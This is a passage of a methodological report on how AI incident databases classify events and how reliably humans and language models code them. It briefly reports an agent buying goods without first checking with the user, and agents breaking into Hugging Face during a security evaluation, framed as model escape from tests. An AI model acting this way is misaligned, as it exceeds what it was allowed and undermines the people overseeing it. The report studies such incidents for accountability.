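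Wang and colleagues argue that incident records should include whether there was a checkpoint for human approval, how many actions the agent took after the last human input, and whether anyone could undo the result. This context can matter as much as the model. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen without checking with him first. If the same model had not been able to make purchases, it could only have returned a list.

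### Invented legal citations in seven schemes

In 2023, a New York lawyer submitted a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited six court cases invented by ChatGPT, which led to sanctions. Bajaj classified the incident in *Evaluation Blindness*. The other rows apply each scheme's definitions to the same facts.

| Scheme | Where the case goes | What this describes |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Misinformation generation hazard | Symptom |
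| MIT causal taxonomy | AI or human; unintentional; post-deployment | Who was mainly responsible, and when |
| *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* | Hallucination; over-trusting AI | Mechanism and a user's decision |
| Paul and Nandy | No category, unless the chatbot was connected to another component | Origin within the system |
| Bajaj | Safety and compliance | Consequence and a missing check |
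| Kumar and colleagues | Human acted on output, if the case counts as an agent incident | Causal role |
| Wang and colleagues | Unclear provenance; failure goes undetected; low autonomy | Interaction and context |

Most of these answers are compatible. A chatbot invented the cases, the lawyer trusted it, and nobody caught the mistake in time. But a chart of "AI failures" would show the incident as a misinformation problem under one scheme, a compliance problem under another and a problem of human trust under a third.

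Bajaj's explanation shows what happens when one class has to cover several dimensions. Two annotators coded the invented citations by their legal consequence, although Bajaj notes that the mechanism belongs under model drift. If the lawyer had spotted the false cases before filing the brief, there would have been no legal consequence, and the same output would have needed a different class. Model drift does not fit well either, because Bajaj defines it as a change in a model's outputs over time, which excludes a model that has always invented citations.

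With separate dimensions, the symptom is that the chatbot cited nonexistent cases, and the mechanism is that it generated plausible text with no source behind it. The context is a court filing by a lawyer who relied on the output. The lawyer's decision to file it unchecked is a contribution and has its own row. The organisational cause stays "unknown" unless a source describes the law firm's rules. If another lawyer cites a repealed regulation because a research tool's index is out of date, the symptom and mechanism change, but the context and the lawyer's contribution stay the same. An analyst could then count both cases as unchecked AI output in court, or separate them to see which technical problem is more common.

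The boundary between symptom and mechanism depends on the observer. A lawyer who finds a false citation might call hallucination the explanation, while an engineer would look for the cause of the hallucination. A workable rule is to count something as a symptom only if a user or bystander could detect it by comparing the output with the outside world, without access to the system. This rule admits "cited a case that does not exist" as a symptom but excludes "generalization failure".

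Organisational causes need a stricter rule because almost any incident looks preventable afterwards, so "lack of safeguards" would fit nearly every record. Coders should record a missing safeguard as a cause only if a source identifies the safeguard and gives a reason to expect it, such as a law, a professional duty or the organisation's own policy. In the lawyer's case, a professional duty to verify citations would justify recording the lawyer's failure to check them, but it would not show that the law firm lacked a checking procedure.

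## Do people and language models assign the same categories?

A rule for separating symptoms from mechanisms is useful only if different coders who follow it sort the same incidents the same way. Researchers check this by having coders classify the same records separately and measuring how often their codes match. Language models now do much of the coding, so they need the same check.

### Correcting for chance

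The share of records on which two coders agree can be misleading. In the timing facet of MIT's causal taxonomy, 97% of incidents have the value "post-deployment". Two coders who picked values at random in those proportions, without reading a single report, would agree about 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of records on which the coders agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each coder assigned values at random but used each value as often as before. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

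Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 incidents injured someone, and they agree on 92. If each answers "yes" half the time, Pₑ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is 0.42 / 0.5 = 0.84. If each answers "no" 95% of the time, Pₑ is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is only 0.015 / 0.095 = 0.16.

| How often each coder says "no" | Both say "yes" | Both say "no" | Disagree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
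| 50% | 46 | 46 | 8 | 0.84 |
| 95% | 1 | 91 | 8 | 0.16 |

The low kappa reflects a real problem. In the bottom row, each coder found five injuries, but they agreed on only one. An analyst who compared only the totals would miss this disagreement.

Other measures correct for chance agreement differently. Gwet's AC1, which some researchers prefer when one value is very common, is 0.91 for the same row. A single coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying counts.

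Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two coders, missing codes and ordered scales, where confusing "minor" with "severe" can count as a larger disagreement than confusing "minor" with "moderate". With two coders and unordered values, it is usually close to kappa.

### Records with several labels

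Kappa assumes that each coder gives a record one value. But a company may respond to an incident by apologising, withdrawing the product and settling a lawsuit. If one coder records the apology and the withdrawal, and another records the withdrawal and the settlement, they partly agree. The Jaccard index measures this by dividing the number of labels the coders share by the number that either of them used:

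J = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

Here they share one label out of three, so J is 0.33.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used the index to test a taxonomy of responses to AI incidents. One news article represented each entry from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. GPT-5-mini extracted the reported actions from each article and then gave the record up to five of 32 labels. Two people coded 300 of these records without seeing the model's labels or each other's.

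The two people shared 931 labels out of the 1,417 that either assigned, which gives an index of 0.66. They chose exactly the same set for only 81 of the 300 records. The published totals imply that one of them assigned about 1,080 labels and the other about 1,265, so they differed partly in how many labels they thought a record needed. With totals that far apart, the index could not have been higher than 0.86.

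Better instructions might have helped. Popchanovska and colleagues wrote rules for the boundaries between categories, such as how to code an internal reform that follows a regulator's order. They used these rules to build the taxonomy but left them out of the classification prompt that both the model and the two people worked from. The prompt contained only the label names and some general instructions.

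The index for a whole dataset can be calculated by averaging the scores of individual records or by pooling all their labels. Suppose two coders give one record the same single label, and on another they share one label out of five. The average of the two scores is (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6. Pooling the labels gives 2/6 = 0.33, because the record with more labels counts for more. In this study the choice made little difference (0.68 against 0.66), but a paper should state which version it uses.

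The Jaccard index does not correct for chance, and it ignores labels that both coders left out. To include those omissions, Popchanovska and colleagues also treated each label as a separate yes-or-no question and calculated kappa. The pooled kappa for the two people was 0.76, but the lowest kappa for a single label was 0.17, for protections against conflicts of interest. A label can therefore be too unreliable to count even when the pooled kappa is good.

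### How well people agree on AI incidents

The largest human study here, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), coded 1,331 reported incidents involving people under 18, most of them from the OECD monitor. Two coders separately classified a random sample of 150 before discussing them. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode, the mechanism most directly involved. Kappa was 0.58 for a yes-or-no flag marking cases where the reports did not confirm that harm had fully materialised.

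Standards for judging these figures differ. Krippendorff recommends an alpha above 0.80 for firm conclusions and allows tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80. The statisticians Landis and Koch, whose scale is widely used, call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Jiao and colleagues follow the stricter standard and treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional. The gap between 0.73 and 0.67 is small for a sample of 150, so it is only weak evidence that harms are easier to code than failures.

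The coders disagreed most when separating "contextual norms violation" from "governance noncompliance", and improper use from malicious use. The first two categories contain 625 incidents, or 47% of the total. If coders can't reliably tell them apart, a ranking of failure modes that puts norm violations first (398 incidents) and governance noncompliance third (227) means little, although the combined total may be sound.

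The low kappa for unconfirmed harm suggests that a facet for whether harm occurred may be hard to code, although the interrupted romance scam in Taiwan showed why one is useful. A single flag covers both harm that someone prevented and harm that no journalist followed up. Separate values for "prevented" and "not reported" might improve agreement, though none of these studies tested that.

Some published agreement figures are higher because the coders discussed their differences before agreement was measured. Paul and Nandy report a kappa of 0.84 for coding failures in multi-component AI systems, but only after two rounds of reconciliation. Discussion helps coders produce careful codes and find gaps in the definitions. But a kappa measured afterwards partly reflects how well two colleagues settled their differences, so another team can't use it to judge how well they would agree using the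 written definitions alone.

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller pilot on attacks on AI systems, in which three of the taxonomy's authors tagged five incidents. The Jaccard index ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71. The coders disagreed most on the harm fields, whereas the child-safety coders agreed slightly better on harm than on failures. Bieringer and colleagues point out that two of their three coders had much less background in classifying harm than the third. How hard a facet is to code seems to depend on the coders and their instructions as well as on its subject. Five incidents are too few to say much about any single field.

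### Higher agreement in patient safety

Coders can agree much more closely on hospital incidents. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025) classified 300 Australian investigations with the WHO's patient safety framework in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* Two researchers first coded 20 together, then 40 separately. On those 40, kappa was 0.95 for the main incident type, such as a fall or a medication problem, and 0.82 one level down, where the codes describe what went wrong.

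The task was easier than coding AI incidents from the news because the investigations averaged 21.5 pages, the framework was well established, and the coders had practised together. The drop at the second level is also to be expected, since finer categories give coders more ways to differ. If the scheme has a hierarchy, an analyst can count at the broader level instead.

The kappa of 0.95 shows that people can agree on the type of incident, but the study has no comparable figure for causes. Five researchers classified the contributing factors, although each report had only one reader. They settled unclear cases in weekly meetings, where one discussion was about how to tell an organisation's policies from local practice.

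Falessi and Cantone (2006), in *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification*, found that training was also necessary for agreement on software defect types. They trained 112 students for six hours in IBM's defect types, then had them classify defects planted in 28 pieces of code. The students mixed up some similar types. Because the students had not written or repaired the code, they were more like someone classifying an AI incident from outside than like IBM's programmers. Planting the defects also let the researchers check whether a classification was correct, which they could not tell from agreement alone.

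### Language models as coders

In the study of incident responses, GPT-5-mini agreed with each of the two people more than they agreed with each other. Its Jaccard index was 0.76 with one person and 0.81 with the other, compared with 0.66 between the two people. This can happen if each person has different quirks and the model usually follows the most common reading. Both people's quirks then lower their agreement with each other, while only one person's quirks lower that person's agreement with the model.

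This result doesn't measure how well the model extracted actions from the articles, because the two people read the model's list of actions instead of the original article. If the model had missed a lawsuit, they could not have coded it. Popchanovska and colleagues checked the extraction separately by having another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compare 375 extracted statements with their articles. It judged 87% of them faithful, and the errors were concentrated in non-English articles.

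ChatGPT did worse in the security pilot, where its agreement with the human coders was about 0.55. Bieringer and colleagues concluded that language models should only support human coders. That conclusion was reasonable for the system they tested, but the GPT-5-mini result suggests it does not hold for every model and task.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tested individual parts of a decision. Their method begins with a precise question, such as how many injuries or cases of property damage involved highly automated vehicles. Claude 3.5 Haiku then decides whether each incident matches the subject (here, the right kind of vehicle) and the risk event (injury or damage). It answers "true", "false" or "indeterminate" for each part, and an incident is a full match only if both are true. Three people coded a sample for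 the vehicle question, and four coded a sample for a question about chatbots and self-harm. The table shows the average kappa.

| Question | Decision | Between people | Between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Vehicles | Risk event | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Vehicles | Full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots | Subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots | Risk event | 0.87 | 0.83 |
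| Chatbots | Full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On full matches, the model looks at least as consistent as the people, but it was much worse than they were at recognising the risk event in the vehicle cases. For chatbots, it scored 0.41 on the subject and 0.81 on full matches. This gap is possible because confusing "false" with "indeterminate" does not change whether an incident is a full match. For anyone reusing the subject codes for another purpose, the lower score is the relevant one.

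These averages rest on very few pairs of coders, and Mengesha and colleagues call the test a sanity check. One person's codes matched the model's full-match decisions perfectly, and the researchers suspect that this person had seen the model's labels. They also ran only one model, and only once, so the test does not show whether the model would give the same answers again.

Social media posts are messier than news reports. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to code Reddit posts about AI harms on six features, including who was affected, who was using the AI tool and how severe the author considered the harm. Two reviewers judged between 80% and 100% of the sampled codes correct on five of the features. They judged only 67% correct on the sixth, who was using the tool, and this was also the feature they agreed on least. Many posts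 do not make clear who was using the tool. The sample had only 94 posts for all six features, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The model also gave each post one or more labels from a list of harms. The reviewers judged whether all, some or none of the labels on 60 posts were correct, and gave the same answer for 71.7% of the posts (an AC1 of 0.645). After they resolved their differences, 89% of the labels counted as correct. But the reviewers saw the model's answers instead of coding the posts themselves, which may have made them more lenient. The 89% figure also doesn't account for harms the model missed.

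None of these studies tested the MIT tracker's pipeline. Its models must pick a single risk domain, so two careful coders could easily disagree with them, and with each other, about a case like the deepfake investment scam. To test the relevance scores that MIT has suggested instead, people would have to score a sample of incidents without seeing the model's scores.

### Three models and 6,639 incidents

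The most detailed evidence on individual categories comes from computer security. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the ten most important risks for software built on language models, ranked by experts. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared this ranking with reported incidents. Three models, Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3, each classified 6,639 incidents, assigning each incident to one of 20 candidate risks or marking it out of scope. A human reviewer then judged 1,200 incidents to provide an answer key.

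Precision, the share of incidents under a label that belong there, varied widely between labels. It was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions override the system's own, but 13% for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that many systems use to search documents.

False positives especially inflate the counts of narrow categories. Suppose 10 of 1,000 incidents belong to a category, and a model finds eight of them but wrongly adds 50 of the other 990, about 5%. The category then contains 58 incidents, and its precision is 14%. The model has classified about 95% of all the incidents correctly for this category, but its count is nearly six times the true number.

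Lambros and Wilson use the measured error rates to correct the counts and show wide ranges where the correction is uncertain. An incident database could do the same if people checked a sample of records for every value, but the sample has to resemble the database's records. All 323 hand-verified precision checks in this study were of technical security reports, and none were of the 342 AIAAIC incidents, which read like news stories and are much closer to what most AI incident databases contain.

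### What confused categories reveal

When coders repeatedly disagree over the same two categories, the designer of a scheme can see that the definitions may overlap. Lambros and Wilson call such a cluster of disagreements a "confusion boundary" and attribute it to the categories rather than the coders. Their main example involves the categories misinformation, weaponised use of AI and "cross-modal safety bypass", in which an attack runs through images, audio or video. A deepfake video that spreads political lies fits all three.

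This is another case of cross-classification. Misinformation describes what the system produced, weaponised use describes someone's purpose, and cross-modal bypass describes the route. With separate facets for content, intent and medium, a coder could record all three.

Other confusions need different remedies:

| What coders confused or found hard | Likely reason | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of hidden instructions and prompt injection (Lambros and Wilson) | An attacker may do one in order to do the other | A row for each step of the attack |
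| Improper use and malicious use (Jiao and colleagues) | The difference is the user's intent, which reports may not establish | A facet for intent that includes "unknown" |
| Who was using the AI tool (Rowe and colleagues) | The post often does not make this clear | An "unknown" value |
| Types of harm (Bieringer and colleagues) | Two coders had less background than the third | Guidelines and training |

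The norm violations and governance failures in the child-safety study look like another case of cross-classification. Suppose students use an app to make fake nude images of a classmate. The incident could be coded as malicious use because they meant to humiliate her, as governance noncompliance because the app's maker may have ignored a legal duty, or as a norm violation because the images violate any reasonable norm for how to treat a child. The published codes fit this explanation. Among the 447 incidents of sexualisation or sexual exploitation, the most common failure modes were norm violations (138), malicious use (100) and governance noncompliance (78). Some of that spread must reflect real differences between the incidents, but some may depend on which aspect the coder thought most important.

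To find faults in a list of categories from coders' disagreements, a designer first tabulates every pair of values that two coders gave to the same incident. Large categories produce many disagreements simply because they are large, so the designer compares each count with the number expected by chance. The designer then reads the incidents behind the most confused pairs and asks whether both values could be true. If they could, the list probably has two characteristics of division or the unit of classification is too large. If only one can be true, the definitions need a clearer boundary or the sources lack the information needed to choose between the values.

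Coders can make overlap between categories easier to detect by recording a second choice whenever they hesitate. If one coder chooses "fraud" with "chatbot" second and another chooses the reverse, that is strong evidence of overlap, because both saw the same two things and ranked them differently.

Coders can assign categories consistently even when the categories overlap. A codebook could tell them to choose "fraud" whenever a case involves both fraud and a chatbot. Agreement would rise, possibly to 100%, but the chatbot total would still omit every fraud case that involved a chatbot. Designers should therefore look for overlap before they add precedence rules, because those rules hide it.

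### Why agreement does not prove that a code is right

Coders can agree on the wrong answer, and models may be especially prone to this because they learn from similar text and receive the same prompt. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly for 80% of incidents. If their errors are independent, all three will be right on 51.2% of incidents (0.8³) and all three wrong on 0.8% (0.2³), so a unanimous answer is right about 98% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they will agree on every incident and be wrong on 20%. When agreement is high, the votes alone do not show whether the models are accurate or share the same errors.

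Models could share the error of assigning a category to an incident that fits none. The human reviewer judged about 38% of the OWASP answer key to be out of scope. A frontier model that Lambros and Wilson tested recognised only about half of those incidents as out of scope. If several models tend to make this error, they may well agree with each other, and the database will fill up with incidents that don't belong there.

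OWASP's group on AI agents independently compiled and labeled 46 incidents. When Lambros and Wilson classified these incidents with the same taxonomy, they reproduced only 26% of the label assignments. The collection is small and has a different focus, so this figure is not an error rate for the main dataset. But it shows that three models can agree with each other and still disagree with people who labeled similar events for another purpose.

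The answer key in the OWASP study also has limits. The reviewer first labelled each incident from its text alone, but then saw the models' votes before making a final decision, which may have biased some final labels towards the models' answers. The study describes only one reviewer, so it does not show how often another expert would have chosen different labels.

Several of the models in these studies are also much less capable than current ones. A newer model would probably miss fewer details and make fewer mistakes with technical terms. It still could not find a single correct category for a deepfake that fits three, or tell who used a tool when the post does not make it clear.

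A stronger test of validity would use incidents whose facts became known later. Coders would read only the first news reports of a crash, for example, and an expert would compare their codes with the official investigation. If two coders both blamed the car's camera and the investigators found a braking fault, the coders would have a perfect kappa despite being wrong. This test would show which facets coders can fill in reliably from press reports and which they should leave as "unknown" until someone investigates.

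### The missing comparison between facets and a flat list

None of these studies had coders apply both a faceted scheme and a flat list to the same records, so they do not show directly whether facets improve agreement. They do add to the case for measuring agreement on each facet separately, because an overall figure would have hidden the model's trouble with risk events in vehicle cases and with identifying who used the tool in Reddit posts. The theory of cross-classification also predicts the confusion over deepfakes, but nobody then divided those OWASP categories into facets and recoded the incidents.

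Comparing the published figures cannot supply the missing evidence. The patient safety coders worked from long investigations and reached a kappa of 0.95, while the child-safety coders worked from public reports and reached an alpha of 0.73 or less. The difference could come from the documents, the coders' training, the number of values or the schemes.

A direct experiment could have three groups of coders classify 300 incidents from an existing database. One group would choose a single category from a flat list, a second could choose several categories from the same list, and a third would use facets. The second group is needed to separate the effect of facets from the effect of allowing several labels, because a coder can record both "chatbot" and "fraud" with facets or with any list that permits several labels.

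The researchers would assign coders to the groups at random and give each group the same amount of training. They would also have to develop the flat list and the facets using the same sample of incidents and the same number of pilot rounds. Otherwise the facets might do better only because their designers had worked harder. Four coders per group would classify each incident, with no discussion until everyone had finished. At five minutes per record, the 3,600 codings would take 300 hours.

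Kappa scores for the different lists would not be directly comparable because the lists would have different numbers of values. The researchers could instead choose questions in advance that users of the database would want answered, such as whether the incident involved a chatbot, whether it was a fraud and whether anyone lost money. They would then work out from each coder's entries whether the answer was yes, no or not recorded. For each question, they would measure how often the codes provide an answer and how often two coders give the same one. With a single-choice list, the codes may often fail to provide an answer even though the two coders usually agree.

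The sample should include perhaps 60 incidents with a court judgment or an official investigation. The coders would see only news reports, and experts would answer the same questions from the full documents. The researchers could then measure accuracy as well as agreement. They could also test language models from several companies in all three groups with the same instructions.

Facets would pass the test if people using them answered more of the questions correctly without taking much longer. If people who could choose several labels from the flat list did just as well, most of the benefit would come from allowing more than one label, and a database could allow that without rebuilding its categories.

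## What the coded databases can and cannot show

Nobody has yet tested whether facets make coders agree more often, but published counts from the coded databases are enough to check whether a facet is useful for analysis. A useful facet divides the records into groups of reasonable size and adds information that the other facets lack.

### How evenly a facet spreads the records

Entropy measures how evenly a facet spreads records over its values:

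H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of records with value i, and the result is in bits. A facet with two equally common values has an entropy of 1 bit. If every record has the same value, the entropy is 0, and an analyst learns nothing from the facet. The maximum for k values is log₂ k.

The timing facet in the MIT tracker comes close to 0. An older version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Classification Overview*, put 2% of incidents before deployment. If the other 98% came after it, the entropy is

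H = −(0.02 × log₂ 0.02 + 0.98 × log₂ 0.98) = 0.113 + 0.029 ≈ 0.14 bits

The figure has hardly changed since. The MIT AI Risk Repository's current charts show 2%, and its timeline shows no more than a few percent in any year. The table uses the exact counts that the AI Incident Database publishes for 988 incidents, including those coded "other".

| Facet | Incidents per value | Entropy (bits) | Share of maximum |
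|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 958, 22, 8 | 0.22 | 14% |
| Entity | 699, 281, 8 | 0.93 | 58% |
| Intent | 560, 416, 12 | 1.07 | 67% |
| Risk domain | 283, 261, 219, 109, 76, and 40 in the last two | 2.3 to 2.4 | 83% to 84% |

Low entropy is a reason to re-examine a facet, but entropy alone can't justify keeping one. The day of the week, which fails Mill's test, would score about 2.8 bits, more than any facet in the table. Coders who picked risk domains at random would also produce high entropy.

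### Why a rare value can be worth recording

Entropy is an average over all records, so it hides how informative the rare ones are. Learning that an incident happened after deployment gives 0.04 bits, because almost all of them did, while learning that it happened before deployment gives log₂(988/22), or about 5.5 bits.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation with insufficient safeguards. Developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). MIT's taxonomy treats a product as deployed once end users, and not just developers, are using it, so a break-in by a model that only its developers were using would count as pre-deployment. Someone studying how models escape from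 tests needs these cases and, without the timing facet, would have to search some 1,600 incidents for them.

The 2% is also weak evidence that such events are rare. Journalists usually can't see what happens in companies' own tests, so the share depends heavily on what companies disclose. Timing is therefore worth including as a search field, though 22 records are too few to cross-tabulate with many other fields.

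### Whether one facet repeats another

Mutual information measures how many bits one facet reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

In this formula, p(x,y) is the share of records with value x in facet X and value y in facet Y. The result is 0 if the facets are unrelated. If the value of X determines the value of Y, the result equals the entropy of Y, and Y is redundant.

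Cramér's V puts the strength of the link on a scale from 0 to 1:

V = √(χ² / (n × (m − 1)))

Here n is the number of records, and m is the number of values in the facet with fewer values. The χ² statistic is the sum of (O − E)²/E over all cells of the table, where O is the observed count and E is the count expected if the facets were unrelated.

MIT's "malicious actors" domain and its "intentional" value are an obvious pair to test, because the domain's name implies intent. The AIID publishes only separate totals, 283 malicious incidents and 416 intentional ones, and not the number that are both. But the totals limit how far the two can overlap. Even if every malicious incident was intentional, the table would look like this:

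| | Intentional | Unintentional or other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 283 | 0 | 283 |
| Other domains | 133 | 572 | 705 |
| Total | 416 | 572 | 988 |

In this extreme case, V is 0.74 and the mutual information is 0.48 bits, about half of the 0.98 bits in a yes-or-no question about intent. The real overlap is probably a little smaller. If, for illustration, coders marked 14 of the 283 malicious incidents as unintentional, V would be 0.68 and the mutual information 0.37 bits.

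So the link is probably strong, but intent is not redundant. At least 133 of the intentional incidents (32%) fall outside the malicious domain. The older tracker's percentages give nearly the same minimum, about 31%. MIT's definition of "intentional" is broad enough to explain this, since it covers any outcome that someone expected while pursuing a goal, such as bias deliberately programmed into a system. If one of the two must be removed, it should be the reference to malice in the domain list.

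The domain list as a whole may overlap with intent more than this one domain does. For example, the subdomain for false information covers only systems that spread it inadvertently, so nearly all of those cases should be unintentional. Measuring the overlap would require a table of all seven domains against intent.

Overlapping facets can also make one trend look like several. In the tracker's timeline, the shares of incidents that involved fraud, that were intentional, and that had a human as the main cause all grew between 2021 and 2025. Incidents involving systems that generate video, voice or images have also grown sharply since 2022 and now account for around half of those reported. A single deepfake scam can add to all four trends, so a surge in reports of such scams could explain most of the pattern.

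### What the AIID's editors found hard to record

Every count above also depends on how editors turned news reports into incidents. In 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* described the cases that the AIID's editors had found most difficult.

Some incidents have no clear date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the reports do not make clear when the faulty algorithm entered the decision process. The end of the harm is just as hard to date, because some families lost children to foster care. Recent records also have unclear dates. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the incidents that the database added from May to July 2026. Of incidents 1471 to 1592, three have no date and 14 are dated the first of a month, when chance would put about four there. Some of those 14 dates probably stand for a whole month or year. They would have little effect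 on a chart of incidents by year, but would create false peaks in a chart by week.

Repeated events are harder to record separately. A translation system can make the same biased error for thousands of people, and no report will describe each case. Journalists and investigators also group events. For example, one AIID incident covers a US safety regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. An editor can't split the crashes into separate records when the reports contain no details that distinguish them.

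Some harms affect society but have no identifiable victim. The editors' example is YouTube's recommendation system, which reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. The AIID accepts such cases, but the editors consider them perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

The editors also distinguish missing facts that someone has from those that nobody can recover. A company may know which model it used but not publish that information, and a law could require it to. If the system kept no logs, or someone destroyed them, a reporting duty could not recover the missing information. Nor could it settle some causal questions, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system. "Unknown" will therefore remain a common value for causes even if reporting becomes mandatory.

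### How merging and splitting change a category's share

Atherton's list shows how much one editorial decision can matter. Reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to search local coverage and work backwards. The search helped to produce 14 separate records of political fakes, more than half of the 25 political records in the batch. An editor could instead have treated the 14 as a single campaign:

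| Category | As published | With the 14 Kosovo records merged |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27 (18.2%) | 27 (20.0%) |
| Political influence | 25 (16.9%) | 12 (8.9%) |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 19 (12.8%) | 19 (14.1%) |
| All incidents | 148 | 135 |

Merging nearly halves the political share and raises the share of scams, although the scam records are unchanged. Separate records work better for search here, since some of the videos supported the politician Albin Kurti and others opposed him. But Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

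Splitting can have an even larger effect. The same batch has one record for more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system wrongly banned. That record is one of eight in the category for civil rights and institutional decisions, which makes up 5.4% of the batch. If each banned user had a separate record, the category would make up 98%.

The same decision arises when software groups the reports. For *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. They first tried a rule that chains matches together, so that if report A matches B and B matches C, all three count as one incident. A few wrong matches then joined unrelated events, and one "incident" grew to more than 260,000 reports. Their final rule adds a report to an incident only if it matches every report already there. This rule tends to split single incidents into several.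 On a test set with 351 known incidents, it produced 476, or 36% too many.

Mengesha and colleagues found that entry counts can both overstate and understate harm when they searched for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2025, the OECD monitor had 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The AIID had only 12 matching entries, but these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms because some summarised harms across whole platforms. The OECD monitor therefore had over six times as many entries as the AIID, but they described far fewer harms.

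### Developers, researchers and the news

Comparing databases with other sources can show what each tends to miss. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined about 460,000 Hugging Face model cards, in which developers describe their models. They used a language model to sort the risks in these cards into MIT's seven domains, then compared each domain's share with its share of 967 risks from research frameworks and of 869 AIID incidents.

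| Risk domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxicity (44%) and about system safety and failures (37%), which account for 27% and 24% of incidents respectively. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook fraud, manipulation and misinformation.

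That conclusion is plausible for developers of image and voice generators, but the percentages are weak evidence for it. The columns count different things, namely mentions in documents, risks in frameworks and events in the news. Developers also copy each other's text. Of the 64,116 cards with a section on risks, 96% had a section identical to another card's, and the comparison includes these duplicates. A paragraph about bias in one popular model can therefore be counted hundreds of times. And most models on Hugging Face process language, so many of their developers had little reason to mention deepfake video.

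The gap for socioeconomic harm more likely reflects a limit of the incident data. Rao and colleagues note that such harms develop slowly and are harder to trace, so news outlets are less likely to report them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative similarly says its severity scale misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. For the same reason, Jiao and colleagues expect their child-safety data to undercount growing emotional dependence. The 4% in the incident column is therefore not evidence that researchers worry too much about these harms.

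### Faults that a better scheme can repair

Several of these problems come from how databases store what their editors already know. Better fields would fix them:

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| General articles counted as events | Some of the OECD monitor's 77 self-harm entries | A field for the kind of record, such as single event, campaign or general warning |
| Several records for one event | Duplicates among the same entries | Links between records |
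| One record for many harms | 8,000 banned Discord users | Lowest and highest estimates of the number of people harmed |
| False precision in dates | Events dated the first of the month | A field for whether the day, month or only the year is known |
| Mixed categories | Attacks carried out by AI agents | Separate facets for the technology and for misuse |

The last row comes from the AI Incident Database's roundup for February to April 2026, which put failures of AI agents in one group and cyberattacks and misuse in another. Some cases fitted both, and Atherton sorted them by whether the main problem was ordinary failure or abuse.

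Records need a version number for the coding procedure as well as for the list of values. The share of incidents in the MIT tracker that counted as high-risk under the EU AI Act fell from 35% in an older version to 26% in the current one. The tracker also grew from about 1,200 incidents to about 1,600, so the number of high-risk incidents stayed at roughly 420. Either almost none of the new incidents were high-risk, or the tracker's models reclassified old ones. The second explanation is more likely, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative announced in June 2026 that it would reclassify the whole database with revised instructions for this category. The lower percentage therefore probably doesn't reflect a shift towards less risky uses of AI.

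### What the news leaves out

No set of fields can add events that never reached the database. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that an event must pass through to get there. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record the event and disclose it. The report then has to be picked up by the database and judged to meet its inclusion rules.

Differences at each filter multiply. Nobody knows the real percentages, but suppose that crashes of automated cars have a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, while unfair credit decisions have a 50% chance. About 53% of the crashes would enter the database (0.9⁶), but only 1.6% of the credit decisions (0.5⁶). If the two were equally common, the database would contain 34 times as many crashes as credit decisions.

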